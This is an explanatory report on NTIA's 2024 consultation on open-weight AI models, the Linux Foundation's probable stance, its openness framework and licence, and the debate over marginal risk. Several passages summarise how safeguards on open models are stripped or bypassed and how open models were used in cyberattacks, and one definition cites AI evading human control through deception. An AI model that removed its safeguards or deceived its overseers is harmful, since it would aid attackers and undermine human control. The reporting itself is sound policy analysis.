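# The Linux Foundation and NTIA's 2024 consultation on open-weight AI models

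## What did the US government ask about open-weight models in 2024?

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened a public consultation on AI models whose weights anyone can download. The NTIA is the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. It asked what risks and benefits such releases bring, and whether and how the government should support or restrict them. Companies, researchers and civil society groups replied. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects, reportedly also replied, supporting open models and community governance, in which contributors control a project under published rules, often with a neutral foundation as host. No copy of its filing has been found.

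### Model weights and the effects of releasing them

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output for a given input. A developer can keep the weights private and still let people use the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API) that other software calls. Policy writers call this kind of controlled access "structured access". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code.

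After the consultation, NTIA published its findings in the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). In the background chapter, NTIA names three consequences of releasing a model's weights.

The first is that other people can customise the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Without any new data, they can also store the weights at lower precision, remove some of them, or merge several models. All of this takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Customisation also lets an attacker train away the safeguards and share the altered copy. Users of closed models can get around safeguards too, with cleverly worded prompts or by fine-tuning through an API, but NTIA found significantly fewer model-based safeguards on open-weight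 models overall.

Second, the developer can no longer see who uses the model, moderate its use, or withdraw access. A model-hosting site such as Hugging Face can take down a page, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can share them by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

Third, people can run the model on their own machines or on rented ones. A hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential data to the developer. But the developer cannot monitor for misuse as it could if people used the model through an API. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work.

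### From the executive order to the request for comment

The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), acknowledges "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" when a developer posts the weights of a powerful model online. It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, 270 days to gather public views and report to the president with recommendations. The order listed three topics for the consultation:

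- the risks when people fine-tune these models or remove their safeguards
- the benefits to AI innovation and research, including research on safety
- the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage both.

The mandate covered only what the order called dual-use foundation models. By the definition in the Federal Register, a model belongs to this class if it meets all of these conditions:

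- its training used broad data
- it generally uses self-supervision, that is, it learns from raw data without human labels
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters
- it is applicable in a wide range of contexts
- it performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer includes safeguards against these uses, which is important for open weights because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

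The definition's boundary was inexact. "Tens of billions" of parameters is not a precise threshold, and NTIA later gave models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what falls outside. The last condition depends on what a model could do after modification, which is hard to know before someone modifies it. NTIA also invited comments on models outside the definition, so respondents could discuss smaller ones.

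The notice appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024 and gave the public 30 days to comment, until 27 March. Comments went into the consultation's public file on regulations.gov, docket NTIA-2023-0009, where NTIA said it would generally post them unchanged. Executive Order 14148 rescinded the order that had called for the consultation on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, although Executive Order 14409 of 2026 contains some similar tasks.

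### The nine questions

NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, contained nine numbered questions, most with several lettered parts, after a short summary of the case for each side. NTIA wrote that open models help small firms and universities, promote competition among businesses that build on AI, and let outside experts scrutinise the technology. As risks, it cited the falling cost of fine-tuning and the lack of monitoring, which could make it easier to produce fake intimate images or mass disinformation. It also noted an argument that open models help attackers devise methods that work against closed ones.

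| Questions | Subject | What NTIA needed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The meaning of "open" and "widely available" | Which releases count, and how soon open models catch up with closed ones |
| 2 and 3 | Risks and benefits compared with closed models | Whether releasing weights adds dangers or advantages of its own |
| 4 and 5 | Other components, testing and safeguards | Whether technical measures can limit harm before or after release |
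| 6 | Competition, licences and the open-source precedent | How far lessons from open-source software apply to weights |
| 7 | Governance | Who should act, and by what voluntary, domestic or international means |
| 8 and 9 | Change over time and anything omitted | Which policies and thresholds will still make sense later |

NTIA's second question was how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, and part of it extended the comparison to other software and information resources. NTIA later based its whole analysis on this idea, which it called marginal risk: the risk that releasing weights adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. Its test, which also applies to benefits, has three conditions. The risk must differ in size between open and closed models of the same class. It must be greater than the risk from smaller models or from technology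 such as search engines. And it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from models already in circulation, since nobody can withdraw those.

Commenters generally accepted this approach, but it is demanding. NTIA acknowledged that researchers mostly study models already released, so their results provide a baseline but reveal little about the next model. Evidence that would justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release. NTIA also warned against treating the approach as permission to release an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist.

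Question 1 of the request asked how long an open model takes to match a closed one, and what might change that interval. If the interval is short, keeping a model's weights private delays the spread of a capability but doesn't prevent it. Question 8 asked whether a regulatory threshold based on computing power would remain a useful guide to risk, particularly for open weights. The order had used 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training as an interim threshold for reports to the government.

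### What an open-source host had to consider

Several of NTIA's questions concerned matters that an organisation hosting open-source projects deals with every day, including the meaning of "open". NTIA noted that neither "openness" nor "wide availability" had an agreed definition. It asked whether to define wide availability by the number of recipients, with 10,000 entities, a million entities and open publication as possible thresholds. GitHub, the code-hosting platform, objected in its comment that publication alone does not make something widely available. NTIA quotes it as saying that "the default state is obscurity" and that availability depends on discovery through online platforms. On that view, a host also affects how widely a model spreads.

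In Questions 2, 3 and 4, the NTIA asked how the risks and benefits change when training data, source code or other components are available along with a model's weights. In Question 5, it asked which components outsiders need to evaluate, certify or red-team a model (probe it for failures by attacking it), and who should have them. Someone with only the weights can run and fine-tune the model, but also needs the data and code behind a result to reproduce it. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's umbrella organisation for open-source AI and data projects, has its own scheme for classifying models by their components, the Model Openness Framework.

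Much of question 6 is about licences. NTIA asked which ones are most common for open weights, what trade-offs each involves, and whether incompatible terms stop people from combining components. It also asked whether standard terms for weights would help, and in what ways open-source software policy is a fair analogy. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but NTIA noted in its report that restrictions on use and redistribution can be hard to enforce.

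The hardest questions for a host are about governing a model after its release. In Question 5, NTIA asked whether anyone can regain control of weights already in circulation, at what cost and how reliably. In Question 7, it asked what kinds of entity should lead on which parts of governance, and whether non-government bodies should support the government in setting risk metrics and standards. It also asked whether hosting services such as Hugging Face and GitHub should carry models that fail safety standards, and who should write those standards. Community governance answers some of these questions better than others, because a foundation can decide who approves changes to a project, what its documentation must contain and what goes into the next version, but doesn't have comparable control over copies on other people's computers.

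### The respondents and the Linux Foundation

NTIA counted 332 comments and held two public events. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, gives the number of comments as 362; the reason for the difference is unclear. NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, recommending that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for now.

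The Linux Foundation is an Oregon mutual benefit corporation, tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. A separate body, LF Charities, takes charitable donations. In the year before the consultation, the Linux Foundation had 1,709 members and forecast revenue of $262.6 million, according to its *Annual Report 2023* (2023). Membership fees and donations made up 45% of that forecast, project support 26%, events 19% and training 10%. Membership reached 1,906 the following year, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2024), and revenue has since grown to about $311 million, according to Linuxiac's *The Linux Foundation Spent $8.4 Million on the Linux Kernel Project*. The foundation's AI work is mainly in LF AI & Data and the PyTorch Foundation, which manages a leading software framework for building models. Most of these projects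 are tools, but in 2023 LF AI & Data also added RWKV, a large language model with an open-source licence and open governance. The two bodies had 66 projects between them by the time of the *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

Some of the members who fund the foundation had a commercial interest in NTIA's answer. Meta and Microsoft release open-weight models, while GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face run platforms that distribute code and models. People from Meta, Microsoft and GitHub sat on the foundation's board in 2023, and the foundation listed Hugging Face and the data company Databricks among its silver members. All five companies filed their own comments, which NTIA cites. Databricks wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". GitHub argued that the available evidence did not justify government restrictions, and Meta and Microsoft urged NTIA to look at marginal risk.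 Hugging Face described the many ways weights can spread.

These filings give the companies' views and aren't evidence of what the foundation told NTIA. The foundation's members also don't all have the same stake in openness. By 2025 the Linux Foundation also had a director from OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT. NTIA's request had used the model behind ChatGPT as an example of a closed or highly restricted system.

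## What is known of the Linux Foundation's answer and position?

No Linux Foundation filing in NTIA's 2024 consultation has come to light, so the available record does not show whether the foundation filed or what it asked for. Its views have to be inferred from two earlier filings to NTIA, a scheme for classifying AI models, the charters of projects it hosts, and a licence for models. These documents are informative about licensing and governance, but much less so about NTIA's main question, which was whether the government should restrict some open-weight models.

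### The state of the record

NTIA (2024) announced in April that the comments were public on regulations.gov, and checking that docket would settle whether the foundation filed. Web searches for "Linux Foundation" and "LF AI & Data" turn up no comment from the foundation. One could also be filed under the name of a related body, such as the PyTorch Foundation, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) or LF Projects, the company that is the legal home of many of the foundation's projects.

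The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises 31 comments from nonprofits and companies, under a tenth of the total, and none is from the foundation. None of the 286 endnotes in NTIA's final report cites a comment from the foundation either. The foundation may still have filed one, since the Open Source Initiative chose the comments it found compelling and NTIA did not have to cite every commenter.

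The foundation also did not sign *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter that Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology drafted and sent to the Secretary of Commerce on 25 March, two days before the deadline. The signatories were 23 organisations, including the Open Source Initiative, Creative Commons and the research group EleutherAI, and 24 academics. The foundation's absence is weak evidence of its position, because the letter was for civil society groups and researchers, and the foundation is a business league. Many signatories were also sending their own comments, so the letter was not meant to list everyone who favoured openness.

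The foundation reportedly supported open models and community governance. This is unconfirmed, although it would fit with the foundation's past arguments to NTIA.

### Two filings from 2021

In 2021 NTIA was planning a "5G Challenge" to speed up development of open-source software for fifth-generation mobile networks, and asked how to design it. In the Linux Foundation's *Response to NTIA 5G Challenge Inquiry*, Mike Woster proposed that NTIA run any challenge in partnership with the foundation and direct the work into projects hosted there. Woster's main reason was neutral governance, which in the foundation's view puts contributors on equal terms and helps new inventions reach commercial use. Woster also advised that participants write their code in the open from the start, since existing communities respond badly when an outsider delivers a large finished block of it.

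As evidence, Woster cited more than 450 hosted projects "worth over $54B". The dollar figure came from COCOMO II, a model for estimating what code costs to develop, so it does not measure the benefit to users. Woster also pointed out that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had already chosen the foundation as its open-source partner for 5G. The filing was partly a pitch, since many of its answers return to the foundation's own projects and it does not compare the foundation with other possible hosts.

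The second, more technical filing concerned software bills of materials, which list a program's components so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. NTIA asked what such a list should contain at a minimum. Stewart, Winslow and Wheeler (2021) answered for the foundation, question by question, in *SBOM Elements & Considerations*. They wanted a mandatory timestamp. They also wanted several ways to identify the same component, because anyone can recompile open-source code and the result may not match the original file's digital fingerprint. They preferred partial lists to none. They argued that the format should be an international standard that anyone can read for free and that open-source tools support. One format they cited, SPDX, is a foundation project.

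Stewart and colleagues also separated facts from judgements of risk. They wrote that a bill of materials should mainly record what is in the software, because the risk depends on how each recipient uses it. The foundation's later work on AI models has a similar division. But neither filing dealt with technology that might be too dangerous to publish, so both are weak evidence of what the foundation would have told NTIA about model weights.

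### The Model Openness Framework

The foundation's most detailed published work on open models appeared in March 2024, the month NTIA's comment period closed. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) proposed a scheme that classifies a model by which components the developer releases and under what licences. Two of the seven authors, Matt White and Ibrahim Haddad, worked at the Linux Foundation. Others came from IBM, universities and the Generative AI Commons, an open-membership group within LF AI & Data. The Generative AI Commons later condensed the paper into formal requirements in LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). Both documents concern how to describe a release, and neither is a submission to NTIA.

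White and colleagues wanted to counter "openwashing", in which companies call a model open source although its licence restricts users or the developer has withheld most of what went into it. To do this, they separated two things that people often mean by "open". *Completeness* describes which components the developer has released, and *openness* describes whether the licence on each component lets anyone use, study, modify and redistribute it for any purpose. A component is either open or not, while completeness has three classes.

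| Class | What the developer must release | What other people can then do |
|---|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Model architecture, final weights, technical report or research paper, evaluation results, model card, data card | Use, fine-tune and redistribute the model, or build a product on it |
| II, Open Tooling Model | Everything in Class III, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data and supporting tools | Check benchmark claims and study the training process |
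| I, Open Science Model | Everything in Class II, plus a research paper, the datasets, the code that prepared them, and weights from intermediate stages of training | Audit the model from end to end or reproduce a similar one |

A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and risks, and a data card summarises the data used to develop it. The framework has 17 components, including two optional ones, sample outputs and metadata.

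The licence rules depend on the type of component. Code needs a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved, such as Apache 2.0. Documents should ideally have the Creative Commons attribution licence, CC-BY-4.0. White and colleagues treat weights as data, so they prefer an open-data licence such as the foundation's own CDLA-Permissive-2.0, though they accept approved software licences too. Training datasets are an exception, because the licence table allows any terms, including no licence at all. A developer can therefore reach the top class with data that others may inspect but have no clear right to reuse. (The paper is inconsistent here, since its list of limitations describes open licences for data as a requirement.)

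To classify a model, its developer:

1. lists everything that went into making it
2. matches each item to one of the framework's components
3. checks that each component has an acceptable licence
4. finds the highest class for which every required component is present and properly licensed
5. records the components and licences in a machine-readable file, and declares the class.

Developers can use a website, the Model Openness Tool, to work out their model's class and get a badge. No central authority checks the result, but other people can dispute a claim they think is false. White and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme relies on honest reporting.

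A developer might release only two of the framework's components, the final weights and the model card, under a licence that forbids military use. Both fail the licence check because an open licence must allow use for any purpose. The developer must leave them out of the machine-readable file, and the release gets no class.

Suppose the developer then drops the restriction and releases the weights under CDLA-Permissive-2.0 and the model card under CC-BY-4.0. Both components are now open, but the release still has no class because it lacks the required architecture, technical report, evaluation results and data card. If the developer adds those under suitable licences, the model reaches Class III, even if the training data and training code stay private.

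The differences between these versions matter little for NTIA's purposes, because the model is open-weight in all of them. The framework shows what users may do with a release and how far they can inspect it. It does not measure how dangerous the model is, and White and colleagues exclude safety, security and red-teaming from its scope. They argue that openness helps with these indirectly, by letting outsiders audit models and data. A Class I model could still meet the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

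The rule against restrictions excludes some well-known releases. White and colleagues count GPT-J, from EleutherAI, as open because it has an Apache 2.0 licence. They class BLOOM, a large language model from the BigScience research collaboration, as "source-available" because its licence limits how people may use it. They also rule out the licence for Llama 2, a model from Meta, a member of the foundation. Such restrictions are often meant to prevent harm, but the framework disqualifies any component that has them, regardless of the motive.

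The Open Source Initiative soon used the framework as the basis for the checklist in an early draft of its definition of open-source AI.

### Who controls a hosted project

The framework has no requirement about who runs a project. The foundation instead relies on charters, which divide control among contributors, paying members and the foundation itself.

KernelCI, which works to improve the quality and security of the Linux kernel, is an ordinary example. Under its charter (KernelCI, 2026), a technical steering committee is responsible for all technical oversight, and the project develops its software under an approved open-source licence. The charter of the ACRN Project, which the foundation also hosts, has nearly the same wording.

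Money goes through a separate body. The Linux Foundation's *The KernelCI Initiative Directed Fund Participation Agreement* (2018) set up a fund to raise, budget and spend money in support of KernelCI. Only members of the foundation could join the fund, and its governing board needed the foundation's approval to amend its charter. LF Energy, the foundation's umbrella for energy software, has a similar division between a governing board, which sets direction and budget, and individual projects, which make their own technical decisions. This form of community governance stops a single company from simply dictating what goes into the code, but it doesn't give every contributor an equal say over spending, and a large member can both help fund a project and pay engineers to work on it.

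Separate rules cover a project's name and its code. According to FOSSFoundation.info, a directory of open-source foundations, the Linux Foundation has a default trademark policy that each project can refine. Trademark ownership varies. For example, Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, owns the registered trademark for Linux, rather than the foundation.

An open-source licence lets anyone, including a dissatisfied contributor, copy the code and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. The new version may need a different name, because the right to copy code does not normally include the right to use its trademark. A steering committee has reason to make decisions that contributors accept, because those who disagree can leave and start a fork. Its decisions apply only to the official version, so it cannot enforce them on forks.

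The foundation has since extended this arrangement to AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. On 9 December 2025 it announced the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), with founding contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. The first projects were the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data; goose, an open-source agent; and AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. In an early update, the new foundation said members were still discussing which decisions belonged to the governing board and which to the technical committee. By February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 146 members, and David Nalley of Amazon's cloud business chaired its board.

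These projects are protocols and tools, and contributing them did not oblige anyone to publish a model. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep the weights of their strongest models private. An organisation can therefore support community governance without supporting open weights, so evidence that the foundation favours community governance is not enough to establish its position on open weights.

### A licence for whatever the developer shares

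The clearest development on model weights since 2024 is the OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) licence. The foundation released version 1.0 in 2025 with the PyTorch Foundation. It wrote in *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) that it had worked on the licence with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others. It argued that existing software licences were not designed for models, and that many licences written for open weights excluded certain users or uses.

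The framework had helped create the need for a single licence. Michael Dolan explained in *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), a submission to the Open Source Initiative on the foundation's behalf, that academic researchers who wanted to follow the framework struggled to work out which licence to use for each component. They asked for one licence that could cover everything.

The current version of OpenMDW, 1.1, is a short licence that gives users permission to deal in the model and all accompanying material "without restriction" under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. People who pass the material on must include the licence and any existing notices. Users lose their rights if they sue anyone claiming that the material infringes a patent or copyright, unless they are responding to a lawsuit against them. The licence places no conditions on a model's outputs and lists no forbidden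 uses. The developer gives no warranty, and users have to clear any third-party rights themselves, which could include rights in the training data.

The framework and the licence differ in what they require developers to release. In 2024 White and colleagues wrote that developers "must go beyond" releasing a model and its weights. *OpenMDW a Permissive Future for Open AI Models*, a conference abstract for White, describes it as an advantage that the licence does not require developers to release every element of a model. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, OpenMDW settles what rights people get in whatever the publisher chooses to share. The developer in the earlier example could put the weights and model card under OpenMDW and comply with it fully, even though the release would not qualify for any class in the framework.

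The two are compatible, and people at the foundation promote them together. Osborne (2025), by then a senior researcher there, presented both as remedies for openwashing in *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*. Osborne also said licences matter for regulation, because the EU's AI Act has exemptions for models released under a "free and open source licence", but it is unclear which licences qualify. Le Hors (2026), in *MOT*, still presented the framework with 17 components and three classes in May 2026.

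The 2024 specification requires an approved open-source licence for the model architecture, even in Class III. On a strict reading, a model released entirely under OpenMDW would get no class until the Open Source Initiative approved the licence. Dolan asked it to do so on 13 August 2026. Le Hors summarised the rule more loosely, saying that each component must have an open licence and should have one that suits its type.

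Developers have taken up the licence. When the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 on 28 May, the chipmaker NVIDIA said it would use that version for future releases in four families of open models. By August, Dolan counted 19 NVIDIA models and six Arcee AI models under version 1.1. ByteDance and IBM had used version 1.0. Full releases are much rarer. TechTarget reports a May 2026 survey of 68 models by the analyst Stephen O'Grady, in which 40 were not closed and none of those qualified as open-source AI. A licence that allows partial releases suits that market better than a scheme that ranks developers by how much they disclose, which may partly explain the change of emphasis.

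The foundation still opposes limits on who may use an open model and for what, but it has changed what it asks of developers. It now puts more effort into making any release legally simple, and its published arguments for this are mostly about convenience and confidence for people who build on models.

The framework left out safety, but safety has received more attention since then. Le Hors describes a Responsible Generative AI Framework from the Generative AI Commons, with nine principles that include robustness, safety and control. Le Hors also describes a governance and security baseline for open-source AI projects that was under discussion at OpenSSF. The Responsible Generative AI Framework is guidance for people who build and use AI systems, and a developer can release weights under OpenMDW without following it.

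It is unclear whether the Linux Foundation has presented any of this to the US government, just as it is unclear whether it filed a comment in 2024. The White House published 10,068 comments on its 2025 AI Action Plan, according to the Open Source Initiative, which had submitted one jointly with the Apereo Foundation. No comment from the Linux Foundation has been found among those either.

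## How well does the case for open weights and community governance hold up?

In July 2026 the Linux Foundation joined 31 other companies and organisations in asking US policymakers to support open-weight models and avoid premature restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Mozilla also signed the joint statement, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The statement establishes the foundation's position in 2026, but not what it told NTIA in 2024, if it told NTIA anything.

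The signatories argued that open weights let more people find and fix problems in models, and that they increase competition. Other organisations had made both arguments to NTIA in 2024, and some had also argued that rules should be based on marginal risk. NTIA accepted much of all three arguments, with reservations that matter more now.

### Outside scrutiny and safety

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure, supported open models in its comment. It summarised its reasons in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source*. Security specialists argued for decades about whether to publish tools that attackers could also use. According to CISA, the general consensus is that publishing them helps defenders more than attackers, who would often get the tools anyway.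 CISA expected public study to help secure models in the same way.

Twenty-one researchers from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere made a related argument in a comment published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). They wrote that several kinds of AI security and safety research need the weights, and that some also need the training data. They cited a 2023 index in which developers of open models were more transparent than developers of closed ones on nine of 13 dimensions.

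The comparison with software is weaker when it comes to fixing flaws. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it. A model's developer can also publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep using the old one, and an attacker has good reason to. NTIA found that defences for hosted models, such as screening what users send, do not work reliably once people have the weights.

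CISA partly answered this by separating harms that the person running a model intends from harms they want to avoid. A power company doesn't want a security flaw in its model, so it will welcome outside testing and install a better version. Someone using a model to attack the power company won't install a safer version, and CISA accepted that malicious users will get round many protections. For those cases it wanted other defences, such as filtering training data to keep certain abilities out of widely distributed models, and writing software that resists common attacks.

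Community governance mainly helps with harms that users don't want, because fixes from a project's maintainers reach only the users who choose to install them. CISA also asked sites that distribute models to follow its security principles for package repositories, where programmers get shared code. It asked toolmakers to make components traceable. Tracing a model is difficult. In a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) pointed out that companies can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into products without disclosing where it came from.

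Outsiders also need more than weights to scrutinise a model. CISA warned that people without the training data have limited ability to understand a model or verify that it is secure. The scrutiny argument is therefore stronger for the fullest releases in the Model Openness Framework than for the weights-only releases that the foundation's OpenMDW licence allows.

OpenAI gave NTIA a reason to keep models hosted. Providing access through an API had helped it disrupt hackers linked to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT. NTIA concluded from the same case that adversaries might use closed models, as these hackers did, even when open ones are available. Both points are reasonable, but the case can't show which kind of model attackers use more. OpenAI can count the hackers it catches on its own service, but nobody has a comparable view of people running downloaded weights.

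RAND, a policy research institute, argued that structured access could provide many of the same benefits as open release. A developer might, for example, give vetted researchers the weights without publishing them. This would preserve the developer's control, but if the developer chose the researchers, it could exclude those critical of it.

NTIA mostly sided with openness on testing and safety research. It found that most useful testing requires access to weights, though access alone is not enough for exhaustive testing, and it expected open models to help with safety research. It also wrote that, as models improve, policymakers should weigh this benefit against the danger that some developers will use open weights without regard for safety. It did not conclude that either the benefit or the danger was greater.

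### Competition and control

Stanford HAI argued in its comment that open weights increase competition among businesses that build products on models, since a startup can adapt an existing model instead of paying to train one. It conceded that open models are unlikely to make the markets for computing and specialised hardware less concentrated.

That concession matters because computing determines who can train the next model. NTIA compared the $2.6 billion proposed over six years for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared computing, with the more than $7 billion Meta expected to spend on AI processors in 2024 alone. NTIA concluded that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models, though they could make the markets for applications more competitive. It also saw a risk that many open models would give an impression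 of competition while a few companies still controlled most of the computing and skilled staff.

Mozilla, which supports openness, warned that large firms can co-opt it. NTIA described how this might happen when a company releases a model early and many developers build on it. Their work improves the company's technology at little cost to it, competitors lose users, and the company can later sell licences. NTIA also noted that a few companies came to dominate the technology industry while open-source software was common.

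In *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, Mozilla welcomed NTIA's report and asked for public investment in open-source AI and broad participation in its governance. Neutral hosting by a foundation could help broaden participation, though less when one company trained the model. The foundation can manage the code and documentation, but unless it can pay for the computing to train a successor, it depends on that company for one.

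By 2026 many American businesses depended on open models from China. Nearly 200 startups warned that banning these models would put hundreds of companies out of business and hand the market to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The startups have an obvious interest, but their warning supports the argument that open weights help small firms compete. The House Homeland Security Committee considered the same dependence a danger. It reported that Chinese developers were running at heavy losses with state support, that some new licences required large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. Businesses can keep the weights they already have, but they may not get the next version on the same terms.

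### The marginal-risk test

The signatories of Stanford HAI's comment gave NTIA a method for assessing marginal risk. An assessor has to identify:

1. the threat, meaning who might use the model to do what
2. the background conditions, including existing attacks and defences
3. the evidence that an open model adds to the risk
4. how well defences can cope with the added risk
5. the uncertainties and assumptions in the analysis.

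To judge how much phishing risk open models add, for example, an assessor would have to compare them with people, who can also write convincing phishing emails, and with closed models, which may do so equally well. The assessor would also have to ask whether spam filters and other protections would stop the extra emails.

The researchers applied the test to published studies in seven areas: spear-phishing (deceptive messages aimed at particular people), cybersecurity, disinformation, biosecurity, voice cloning, non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. They found a complete analysis only for child sexual abuse material, and it showed a marginal risk that existing measures did not address. The studies in the other six areas omitted steps, so they neither persuasively showed a marginal risk nor ruled one out. In two preliminary assessments, the researchers then judged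 the marginal risk to be considerable for non-consensual intimate images and low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities, partly because defenders can use AI for the same purpose.

NTIA agreed about sexual images, the clearest evidence of harm from open weights, but most of the models responsible were too small to be dual-use foundation models under the executive order. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator that people have used to make abuse material, has 860 million parameters, far below the order's threshold of "tens of billions". For biological and other mass-casualty weapons, NTIA found that no model available in 2024, open or closed, helped more than information already on the internet.

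Johns Hopkins argued for preparing controls before they are needed. The strongest support for its case is the main weakness of the marginal-risk test, which is that evidence of a model's marginal risk may arrive only after the model's release. The usual reply is that early restrictions on open weights could slow research and push investment abroad, and that the feared ability might never appear. But the government could prepare tests, legal powers and staff without restricting any model, and use the marginal-risk test to decide when to act.

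### NTIA's decision in July 2024

NTIA considered three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and it thought a ban would prevent researchers from gathering the evidence policymakers needed. It also noted that US restrictions would do little if other countries kept publishing comparable models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, but NTIA left that question to later legal analysis.

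NTIA (2024) recommended a three-step cycle. The government first collects evidence through its own research, outside research and audits of leading models, including closed ones. It then evaluates that evidence against thresholds set for each risk. If the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, it acts. Possible actions include restricting access to weights, restricting dangerous materials and working with other countries on shared norms.

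In NTIA's worked example about weapons, the government's response depends on how much expertise a person would need, even with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. If the person needs a specialised doctorate and the materials are heavily regulated, the government does nothing. If someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. NTIA offered this to illustrate the method and left real thresholds to experts on each risk.

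The plan depended on the government acting quickly. NTIA called the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open ones the "policymaking runway". Tests of closed models would give early warning, and restrictions could work best if they came before the capability reached an open model. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

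### The lag and the evidence of misuse since 2024

In 2024, estimates put open models about six to 18 months behind closed ones. The latest measurement is near the bottom of that range, but it covers only cyber skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a data analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Barry finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. This doesn't prove that the overall gap has narrowed, but it suggests that officials who discover a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model have around half a year before anyone can download something similar.

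In spring 2026, Anthropic announced a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could build complete cyber exploits by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could do the same kind of work five months later. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. An attacker who has the weights can also remove the safeguards altogether, which the House Homeland Security Committee says takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

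Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but others have also found it unusually capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The testing firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though it was still behind the leading models overall.

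Laboratory results address only part of the marginal-risk test, which also covers real attackers and defences. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware, LAMEHUG, that used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write commands for collecting files from infected computers. The malware used a copy hosted on Hugging Face, which could in principle have cut it off. A more serious case came in September and October 2026, when an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, wrote that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing computer defences, powered by a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The case is evidence that criminals use open models in damaging attacks, but not that the attacker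 would have failed without one.

Given this evidence, the low rating that the Stanford and Princeton researchers gave one cyber risk in 2024 is a poor guide to the present. They assessed automated vulnerability detection, but the newest models also build working attacks. As Fasano and colleagues acknowledged, defenders can use the same abilities, but they need time to fix the vulnerabilities they find, and a shorter lag leaves them less time.

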